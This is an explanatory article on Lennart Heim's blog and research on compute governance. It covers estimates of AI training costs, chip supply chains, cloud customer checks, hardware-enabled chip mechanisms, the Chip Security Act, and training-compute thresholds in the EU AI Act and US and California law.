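# Lennart Heim's blog on compute governance, chips and export controls

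## The blog, its author and his estimates from public figures

Lennart Heim researches semiconductors and AI policy and writes a personal blog about how governments can use computing power to govern artificial intelligence. Ghost, a publishing platform, lists the blog under the line "Musings on mostly AI Governance". Compute governance, the idea behind much of his work, relies on the fact that training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which, unlike data or code, are physical goods that a state can count and withhold.

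Heim has a background in computer engineering and studied at RWTH Aachen and ETH Zürich. He co-founded Epoch, now Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models and the hardware behind them. He then worked on compute at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he is still an adjunct fellow, and later led the compute team at RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology. RAND is an American policy institute. By May 2026 he had left that post and was working as an independent researcher in Washington, DC.

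The blog was running by the spring of 2022, when Heim posted an estimate of what it would cost to train PaLM, a language model that Google had just announced. He also published short pieces elsewhere, including a four-part series, *Transformative AI and Compute*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its third part, *Compute governance and conclusions* (Heim, 2021), already treated compute as something to govern. Several of the short pieces are early or condensed versions of long papers. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Wiblin and Harris (2023) listed his work to accompany a podcast interview and included a draft report on what happens as training gets cheaper, which later grew into a full paper. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a post on GovAI's site by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, condenses a report by nineteen researchers. Later papers cover legal thresholds for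 training compute, cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators, and US chip controls and China.

### What compute measures

Heim uses "compute" for both computing power and the hardware that supplies it. He told Wiblin and Harris that he means "the physical products we need for developing and deploying AI systems". The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying two of them. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measure how fast a chip or cluster of chips performs it, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed.

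The abbreviations are easy to confuse because engineers often write FLOPS for computing speed and FLOPs for the number of operations. Heim complained in a forum comment that readers kept mistaking his training compute figures, which count operations executed, for a measure of performance. An Nvidia H100 performs around 10^15 FLOP/s and costs about $30,000, according to *GATE* (2025), a paper on the economics of AI automation. At that speed, it would complete roughly 3×10^22 FLOP in a year. PaLM took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP to train, so a single H100 would need about eighty years to train it.

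Speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Chips handle 8-bit numbers faster than 64-bit ones, and AI developers have moved towards the smaller formats, so a chip's quoted speed means little without the number format.

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's developed from graphics processors (GPUs), while Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Such chips have become more expensive but better value. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, with the later chip doing seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

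Developers use compute in two ways. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, by running it over large amounts of data. Inference is running the model, for instance to answer a user's question. Estimates of "training cost" usually cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that companies first spend heavily on smaller experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. The figures that follow exclude these expenses and salaries.

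### What PaLM cost to train

Google did not publish a price for PaLM, but it did publish the hardware and the hours. As Heim quotes the company, the model trained on 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and on 3,072 of them for another 336 hours, "including some downtime and repeated steps". That is 64 days in all. Multiplying chips by hours gives

6,144 × 1,200 + 3,072 × 336 = 8,404,992 chip-hours.

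Dividing the 2.5×10^24 FLOP by those hours, at 3,600 seconds each, gives an average of about 83 trillion operations per second per chip. Google rates the TPU v4 at a peak of about 275 trillion, so the chips ran at around 30 percent of that peak.

Engineers measure efficiency by model FLOPS utilisation, which *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) defines as observed throughput divided by the throughput the hardware would reach at peak speed with no delays for memory or communication. The paper reports 76 percent for PaLM on 64 TPU v4 chips, but only for inference, and only while the model was processing large batches of input text. Such a figure measures a system while it is running. The 30 percent for PaLM's training is averaged over the whole run, including hours when the system was down or repeating steps, so it must be lower than the utilisation a developer would report for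 a smoothly running system. The lower number is the right one for a cost estimate, because a customer who rents chips pays for the idle hours too.

The last input is a price per hour. Heim gives $2 as the on-demand rate for Google's older TPU v3. At that rate, 8.4 million hours come to $16.8 million, the upper end of the $9 million to $17 million that he usually quotes. Because the rate is for an older chip, it probably understates the cost of renting the newer one. The lower end is based on renting an Nvidia A100 from the cloud company Lambda, and works out at about $1.10 an hour. Heim also divided the total number of operations by the number that a dollar of cloud rental buys, which gave $23.1 million.

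All three figures appear side by side in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), whose author, Ben Cottier, thought them too high. Cottier started from the purchase price of hardware:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed per dollar × utilisation × working life).

He assumed 35 percent utilisation and a working life of two years, and took speed per dollar from the long-run trend across 470 GPU models. These assumptions gave an estimate of $3.2 million for PaLM.

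| Estimate for PaLM | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Heim | Chip-hours × rental price of a Google TPU | $17 million |
| Heim | Training compute ÷ operations per dollar of cloud rental | $23.1 million |
| Heim | Chip-hours × rental price of an Nvidia A100 | $9.2 million |
| Cottier | Training compute ÷ operations per dollar of purchased hardware | $3.2 million |

Cottier objects that a cloud price includes the cloud company's profit, which Google did not pay itself. Google Cloud then discounted its TPU v4 prices by 37 percent for a one-year commitment and 55 percent for three years, presumably still at a profit. Taking 55 percent off the highest of Heim's figures leaves $10.4 million. There is a similar gap between estimates of the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3, which Lambda put at $4.6 million and Cottier at $1.1 million. Lambda charged $1.50 per chip-hour where Cottier's purchase price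 worked out at $0.52, and it assumed 25 percent utilisation where he assumed 35 percent, which together account for nearly all of the difference.

Cottier wrote that his estimates were often an order of magnitude below those of sources such as Heim, though for PaLM the gap is only three to seven times. He also had doubts about his own figures. His $3.2 million estimate for PaLM relies on a GPU trend line, because he had no price data for TPUs, and it leaves out energy, networking and the rest of the data centre. He thought true costs were probably about twice the estimates he got from the prices of the actual chips, which were themselves about twice the trend-line estimates. Both corrections together would raise the PaLM figure to around $13 million, which is within Heim's range. The agreement is loose, because Cottier applied the corrections to his dataset as a whole and not to PaLM in particular,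 with an uncertainty of more than a factor of ten, but it makes it hard to say that Heim was wrong by a factor of ten.

The two methods mostly measure different things. A rental price is what an outsider, such as a start-up or a government without its own data centres, would pay to repeat the run. Cottier himself described Heim's figure as the cost "assuming you are not Google". An ownership cost is how much of the value of Google's hardware the run used up. The rental price is the better guide for a regulator who wants to know how many organisations could afford to train such a model, but the wrong figure for Google's accounts.

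Later work narrowed the dispute. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) made a fuller estimate of ownership costs that included servers, networking and energy, and wrote hardware down by roughly 28 percent in its first year as better chips appeared. Cloud prices were about twice as high as this estimate on average, rather than ten times. Costs grew at nearly the same rate under both methods, 2.4 times a year for ownership and 2.5 for rental, so the choice of method hardly affects trends. They also estimated the upfront cost of buying the hardware, which neither side of the PaLM argument had done. For GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, they put the hardware value and energy used in training at $40 million, but a company that could not rent at that scale would need $800 million to buy the hardware.

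### Extrapolating to the size of an economy

Heim soon used PaLM as a reference point for larger models, after someone asked about one with ten trillion parameters. Trained on as much data as DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws recommend for its size, such a model would need about 1.3×10^28 FLOP, or 5,200 times as much as PaLM. It would cost between $47 billion and $88 billion at PaLM's rental rates, and training would take 912 years on the machine used for PaLM. The cost estimate assumes 2022 prices for computation, so it does not forecast what such a model would cost later.

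In 2023 Heim extended the trend in training costs and warned that the hardware cost of training one frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s, as Meyer (2024) reports in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. A 2022 paper Heim co-wrote found that the compute used for leading models had been doubling about every six months, or quadrupling each year. Jaime Sevilla, the paper's lead author and the director of Epoch AI, told Meyer that hardware and efficiency gains offset this by a factor of about 1.3, so cost roughly triples each year. If cost tripled annually from GPT-4's $40 million in 2023 and US GDP stayed at its 2021 level of $23.3 trillion, the cost would pass GDP in 2035.

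That date depends heavily on the growth rate. At the 2.4-fold growth that Cottier and colleagues measured, the crossing moves to 2038. An earlier report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, assumed that compute doubled every 3.4 months and had its cost reaching US GDP by about 2027. In his 2023 report, Cottier chose a lower ceiling of 1 percent of GDP, or $233 billion. If the historical trend continued, a single run would cost that much in 2032, but his best guess, which allowed for spending to slow, was 2040, with a range from 2033 to 2062.

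Heim did not expect anyone to spend a country's GDP on a training run. "At some point you will hit the limits," he told Meyer, adding that the resulting capabilities would have to be "quite good" to justify spending even 1 percent of GDP. The projection can thus be read as an argument that the trend must break at some unspecified point.

The newest figures suggest that growth in training costs has already slowed. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart drawn from Epoch AI's database and current to July 2026, puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That is roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 a little over three years earlier, which means costs doubled each year. If they had tripled each year, the most expensive run would have cost about $1.6 billion by then, and with 2.4-fold annual growth it would have cost about $740 million. In August 2023 Dario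 Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected even faster growth, with models costing over $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion by 2025. If costs keep doubling each year from around $400 million, a single run would cost as much as the entire US GDP of 2021 in about 2042, some seven years later than tripling implies.

These estimates cover figures that companies no longer disclose, and they could omit unannounced runs. They also cover only the final run. If developers now put more of their compute into the experiments and synthetic data that Denain and Wu describe, the cost of a final run can grow slowly while the total cost of producing a new model grows faster.

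## The argument for governing AI through compute, and proposals for tracking it

Few organisations can afford a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and those that can need a large building full of specialised chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base their case for governing AI through compute on this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the long report behind Heim's GovAI post. Developers have reliably made models more capable by using more compute, which they have obtained mainly by buying more chips. Training compute doubled every six months, while the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so falling prices explain little of the growth. Anyone who wants to build the most capable model therefore has to assemble an ever larger cluster, which a government can look for.

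Regulators usually wait until a product exists and then restrict harmful uses of it. The authors think this would fail for the worst risks from AI. Running one copy of a model takes little compute, and anyone who has its weights (the file of trained parameters) can share them, so a regulator could not expect to find every copy. A single use can also do lasting damage, for instance if someone circulates a pathogen design produced by a model.

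Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a company that such rules would cover. In the shorter version of the report, Heim and colleagues call readers' suspicion of bias "healthy" and add that no author necessarily endorses every statement. The full report describes twelve possible policies without prescribing any.

### Four properties of compute

Heim and his co-authors argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few companies control its supply.

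Compute is detectable because of its scale, whereas a dataset or an algorithm fits on a hard drive. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon had announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, before counting networking and cooling. Heim and Konstantin Pilz, a researcher then at Georgetown University, estimated that only about 140 data centres worldwide were above 100 megawatts in 2023. But finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it, and most large ones hold general-purpose hardware that looks the same from a satellite.

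*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a rough test of how much an outsider can find by comparing the clusters it identified with estimates of total chip production. It covered between 20 and 37 percent of the H100s that Nvidia made up to late 2024, but a much smaller share of Google's TPUs and of the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Google and the other big cloud companies keep their own chips in-house and have little reason to publish where they are. A government has better tools, including satellites and intelligence services, but the low coverage suggests that it would also need to require companies by law to report.

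Excludability means that the holder of a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip busy with one job also cannot do another. Published data and algorithms lack both features because anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and the original owner cannot take the copies back. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

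This control weakens once a trained model is public, because people can use the model without the training cluster. Researchers spent $200 and used one GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had released. An appendix compares chips to uranium but notes that the analogy doesn't hold here. A state that obtains a bomb design still has to enrich uranium, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights skips the expensive training.

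Regulators can quantify compute by counting chips and looking up their speed and memory, which makes a legal threshold on training compute workable. Talent has no comparable measure. Citation counts, for example, vary between fields and favour older researchers. However, training compute is a poor guide to the danger of a small, specialised model. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, around a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A successor trained on biological data might help someone identify a new pathogen. Any threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models of the same size, and the authors accept that dangerous small models need other kinds of regulation.

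The table gives the report's grades for each input and for the trained model that comes out. They are the authors' judgements, not measurements.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
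| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute's advantage as a target for governance may not last. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware reduce the compute needed for any given capability each year, so more people can reach it without a cluster large enough to notice. One reply is that the same improvements also help the largest developers, and that the most capable models will stay expensive as long as extra compute keeps improving them. That reply holds for dangers that first appear in the most capable models, but only temporarily, because others can later reproduce those models at lower cost. Wiblin and Harris suggested in 2023 that a home computer might be enough within a decade or two.

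### How companies make AI chips, and how few they make

AI chip production starts with design, where Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Epoch AI uses a broader measure that also counts processors such as Google's TPUs, and puts Nvidia's share of all AI computing capacity in use at just over 66 percent.

The designer sends the plans to a factory, nearly always one owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Lithography machines there use light to print the circuit pattern onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The factory then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival could not quickly build its own. Some analysts think older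 machines could also produce high-end chips, but much less efficiently.

A logic die also needs a fast supply of data, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. The last main step is advanced packaging, which joins the logic dies and memory stacks on a single base. The leading version is TSMC's CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The finished chips go into servers and data centres, many of which belong to a few cloud companies.

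Rules for high-end data-centre AI chips need not affect ordinary devices such as phones, laptops and games consoles. Heim and Pilz made this point in a 2024 post that compared the number of these chips produced in 2022 with overall chip production. Sastry and colleagues report the post's finding that AI chips made up less than 1 percent of chips manufactured at 7 nanometres or finer, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The separation could weaken, because a determined group could in principle link many gaming GPUs together, with some loss of performance.

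The share is very different further up the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and of its high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. The 12 percent is consistent with Heim and Pilz's figure because they counted finished chips, and one AI processor takes up far more silicon than a phone chip. Their figure is also three years older, and Epoch AI looked only at the newest manufacturing processes, from 3 to 5 nanometres.

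For a regulator, the 2025 figures make memory and packaging better control points than logic. Restricting advanced logic would affect phone and computer makers, who buy most of it, while restricting high-bandwidth memory would affect almost only AI. Anyone who knew how many memory stacks the three manufacturers had shipped could therefore estimate how many AI chips existed, without relying on the chip designers' own figures. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, memory also became the bottleneck during 2025 as packaging capacity expanded, and Nvidia's share of consumption rose from about 45 percent in early 2024 to over 75 percent at the end of 2025.

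### What governments could do with this control

Sastry and colleagues group the possible policies by purpose: visibility (knowing who is building what), allocation (directing compute towards some projects or countries and away from others), and enforcement (stopping or punishing those who break the rules). Governments already practise allocation when they give academics time on public supercomputers or bar companies from selling chips to a rival country.

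Some of the proposals would give the state far more power. A government could buy a large reserve of chips, then release or withhold them to speed up or slow down AI progress as a whole. Several countries could also pool their compute in a single project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The paper describes control over the reserve as a power that society rarely entrusts to policymakers, and warns that in the worst case an oppressive government could capture the joint project. It proposes confining compute rules to industrial-scale AI hardware and to harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, and subjecting regulators to judicial review. Those limits would protect ordinary computer users but do less about the concentration of power, because the rules would still leave the most capable models under central control.

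### Checks by compute providers

Most proposals for tracking compute start with the companies that rent out chips. A know-your-customer check, an idea borrowed from banking, would require a cloud company to identify who is behind a very large order and report it to the government. In his 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. A regulator could reach many of them through a few providers. He also wanted a register of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. He returned to the role of cloud companies in a later paper, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024).

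The market still partly suits this approach. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Google and Meta, however, train models on hardware they own. Checks on customers would miss those training runs, so the two companies would have to report them themselves.

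Cloud providers have built their business on knowing little about their customers' work. Heim's example was Netflix, which runs on Amazon's cloud even though Amazon has a competing video service, because it trusts that Amazon cannot see what it is doing. But a provider has to know how many chips a customer used and for how long to calculate the bill. It can also see how the chips are networked and how much internet traffic they handle. A cluster that answers users' questions constantly exchanges data with the internet, whereas one training a model mostly reads data stored nearby. A provider can use this information to detect a large training run without seeing the data or the model.

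President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, told the Commerce Department to require such checks for foreign customers who bought enough compute to train a model with 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues put the price of that much compute at no less than $100 million, to show that no individual, university laboratory or start-up would come under the rule. The true price was probably much higher. They assumed an H100 running at 30 percent of a peak of 990 trillion operations per second and renting for about $5.60 an hour, and these inputs give roughly $100 million for GPT-4's estimated 2×10^25 operations. For 10^26 operations, the same calculation gives

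10^26 ÷ (990×10^12 × 0.3 × 3,600) × $5.60 ≈ $520 million.

Ordinary customers would have lost almost no privacy, at least at first. Critics worry that a fixed threshold will cover more and more of the industry as companies use more compute. A spy who obtained the reports would also learn which companies were training what, and on how large a scale, so the regulator would need very good security. Providers earn more when they approve an order, so under the proposal the government would set the conditions and providers would only enforce them.

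A customer could avoid such checks by renting chips in a country without them. When Wiblin raised this, Heim answered that the United States and its allies could sell chips only to countries that enforced the rules. Checks by providers therefore depend on export controls and on knowing where chips go after their first sale.

### Mechanisms inside the chip

Sastry and colleagues suggest tracking chips after a sale through an international registry in which manufacturers, resellers and owners record every transfer. Each chip would carry a hard-to-forge identifier, perhaps based on tiny physical differences between chips. The registry would show who should have each chip, but it would not verify that owners had reported truthfully.

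Hardware-enabled mechanisms would build the check into the chip. One design adds a small co-processor that holds a digital licence from the regulator, and the chip slows down or stops if nobody renews it. Another lets a chip communicate at full speed with a fixed group of chips and only slowly with others. A buyer could then run a small cluster but could not connect thousands of chips to train a leading model. Under the most drastic design, a large training run could start only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

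Heim's blog post *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* sets out an order for choosing between such designs. A policymaker should begin with a threat model, which describes who might do what harm and by what means. They should then work out what assurance would reduce the threat, such as "this chip is in the country where we sold it", and finally ask which mechanism could provide that assurance and how well it would withstand the adversary in question. Sastry and colleagues give the reason in a footnote: "There is no mechanism that differentiates 'good AI' from 'bad AI.'" A chip receives only a stream of very simple instructions, and a harmful model uses the same arithmetic as a harmless one.

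Working in this order shows how little a given mechanism may cover. If the threat is a secret attempt to train a leading model, the assurance needed is that nobody has joined too many chips together, and a limit on networking could provide it. That limit would not stop someone from using one GPU to remove the safety training from a published model. A location check could expose a smuggled chip, but it would not reveal what a chip's lawful owner is computing, or for whom.

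Heim also doubted that the hardware would be secure. He told Wiblin and Harris that policymakers "just always love hardware" and tend to assume it will work, whereas the iPhone's security took years to build and an attacker with enough money can probably still break it. A chip's owner can open it up and tamper with it, which a cloud customer cannot do, and the cloud provider can reset the chip when the rental ends. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are therefore most reliable in a well-run data centre, but Heim said they may not be needed there because the operator can cut off a customer directly. They would be most useful where the owner is out of reach, but they are also easiest to attack there.

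If chips could be switched off remotely, hackers who gained control of the mechanism could shut down computers that hospitals or banks rely on, and a government could use it against its opponents. Sastry and colleagues would consider remote shutdown only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

Later engineering work has made the designs more detailed but has not removed these doubts. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues examine how chips could report verifiable facts about a training run, such as how much compute it used. They still list protection against tampering as an open problem, and say it may have to withstand attacks by states. They also want guarantees that the mechanism will not leak the owner's data, and designs flexible enough to work across different chips and clusters.

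One attempt to build such a device is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, an open-source design that lets authorised parties change its rules by updating its software. *Can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month. It also says that the devices were not ready for use and that no flexHEG project was still active. The author's explanation is that hardware security in general takes a lot of money and may bring in little revenue.

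### The Chip Security Act

Congress has focused more narrowly on verifying a chip's location. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make it harder to smuggle advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill as drafted allows three kinds of check: inspections of the buyer's premises, statements by the company, or signals from the chip.

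Inspections and company statements need no new technology. The signal is harder. In one common design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by adding delay, but cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key and answers from another machine, so it depends on protection against tampering, which O'Gara and colleagues consider an unsolved problem.

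Manufacturers and lawmakers disagree about whether any of this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this", but "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

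Foster's account is weak evidence about what Nvidia can do, because it is second-hand and Foster supports the bill. At most, it shows that the company thinks it could meet the bill's requirements, not that it already tracks its chips. Both sides may be partly right, since it is much easier to build a chip that reports its location when the owner cooperates than one that a well-funded smuggler cannot fool.

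The bill may soon become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said the package also contains legislation by Senators McCormick, Cotton and Ricketts, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Cotton introduced the Senate version of the Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills being considered for the package in November, so the package probably includes it. In remarks his office released on 6 December,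 Banks urged the Senate to pass the defence bill without delay.

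## Training-compute thresholds: the argument, the laws and the models since

Any duty to report large training runs needs a definition of "large". Most laws that define it use a training-compute threshold, a number of operations above which a model's developer takes on extra duties. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and his GovAI colleague Leonie Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best measure available for identifying models that deserve a closer look. They also think it is too crude to determine what developers must then do about them.

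### The argument for a first filter

Three steps connect training compute to risk. Models trained with more compute predict text more accurately, which researchers measure as a lower "loss". Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, because people can misuse the model for worse purposes and rely on it more heavily. Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because none of these steps is exact. Abilities can jump while loss falls gradually, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with an attack.

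Their reasons for using it anyway are practical. A leading training run can use tens of thousands of chips, so developers plan it carefully and know roughly how much compute it will take before they start, whereas they can't test capabilities until there is a model. Cloud companies can also confirm the compute total independently. A developer could deliberately make a strong model score badly on a test, but cutting compute to stay under a threshold generally makes the model weaker. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares universities and start-ups.

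Under their scheme, a developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The required safeguards would depend on the results. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, may have to begin with training, but the developer should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary. Other laws already use size as a filter. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Heim and Koessler would apply most AI rules, including those on privacy, copyright and discrimination, regardless of training compute.

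### How a developer works out its total

One method uses the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training program performs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

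6 × (405×10^9) × (15.6×10^12) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

The other method starts from chip-hours, as the PaLM estimate did:

training compute = chips × hours × 3,600 × achieved speed per chip.

Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, which ran at roughly 40 percent of their peak of 989 trillion operations per second. That gives about 4.4×10^25 FLOP, 16 percent more than the first method, perhaps because some of the hours went to interrupted or repeated work. By either method, the model's training compute is about four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than half the 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order.

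*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both figures. A large mismatch could expose a mistake or a false report.

Deciding which computation to include is harder. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of data. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model, usually added about 1 percent, and developers did it so often that re-measuring each time would be a burden. A year later, a study by Erben, Heim and colleagues recommended counting all computation that contributes directly to changes in the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training to improve its reasoning.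 Erben and colleagues say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. Not every author necessarily endorses every claim in the study, so Heim may not have changed his mind. The new advice is closer to the EU AI Act, whose preamble counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

### The laws and where they stand

| Measure | Threshold | Further condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
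| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Biden signed it in October 2023; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission can also designate models below the line | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Applied to exports of unpublished model weights | The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025 and dropped it that May |
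| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | The governor signed it in September 2025; it took effect in January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As first passed, over $100 million spent on training compute | The governor signed it in December 2025, with amendments agreed |

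Biden's order told developers to notify the government of training runs above the 10^26 threshold, including planned ones, and to share their safety test results and their measures for protecting model weights. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In an earlier draft of the paper, which he wrote alone, Heim objected that models had already crossed the lower threshold and that a developer could avoid it by adding enough non-biological data. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first public model estimated to exceed 10^26. President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier.

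The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding this threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model should not be classified this way. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know that a model will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, so the first notice may come before the model exists. Developers of models in this category must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

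The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk systems. The amendment rolled back nothing already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so the 10^25 threshold appears to have survived.

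California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold but imposes lighter duties. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These lighter duties fit Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should trigger only modest requirements.

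The resemblance does not show that California used Heim and Koessler's work. Their paper came out in May 2024, too late to have shaped the two earliest thresholds, since Biden signed his order in October 2023 and EU negotiators agreed the AI Act that December. Heim and Koessler say only that both measures are mostly in line with their advice. The documented connection is a later European study by Erben and colleagues, which reproduces Heim and Koessler's diagram of how the Act classifies models. The study came out of the work of fifteen outside experts, whom the Joint Research Centre brought together from September 2024 to June 2025 to advise on applying the Act and comment on the Commission's guidelines. Its main recommendation on the threshold was to raise it to 10^26, which the EU does not appear to have done.

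### Whether compute still tracks capability

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made a prominent case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and training methods let small models outperform older, larger ones. She also argued that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so a fixed threshold may soon cover the wrong models.

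Heim and Koessler accept much of this but reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for, because a filter that only triggers further checks can tolerate errors. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers that cites both sides, grants that outsiders can verify compute and that developers can assess it early. The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden on developers. The sceptical essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* calls Biden's threshold a plausible first draft for getting four leading companies to talk to the government, but rejects thresholds for any rule that places a real burden on developers. The EU requires much more of developers than talking to the government, so errors in its filter matter more than they did under Biden's order.

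Data from Epoch AI give each side some support. Its researchers estimated the training compute of several models from their test scores alone. The estimates differed from the known totals by a factor of 2.2 on average, so compute and test performance are clearly related among models of similar efficiency. But DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with nearly five times its actual compute, so an efficient developer could stay well below a threshold and still match a rival above it.

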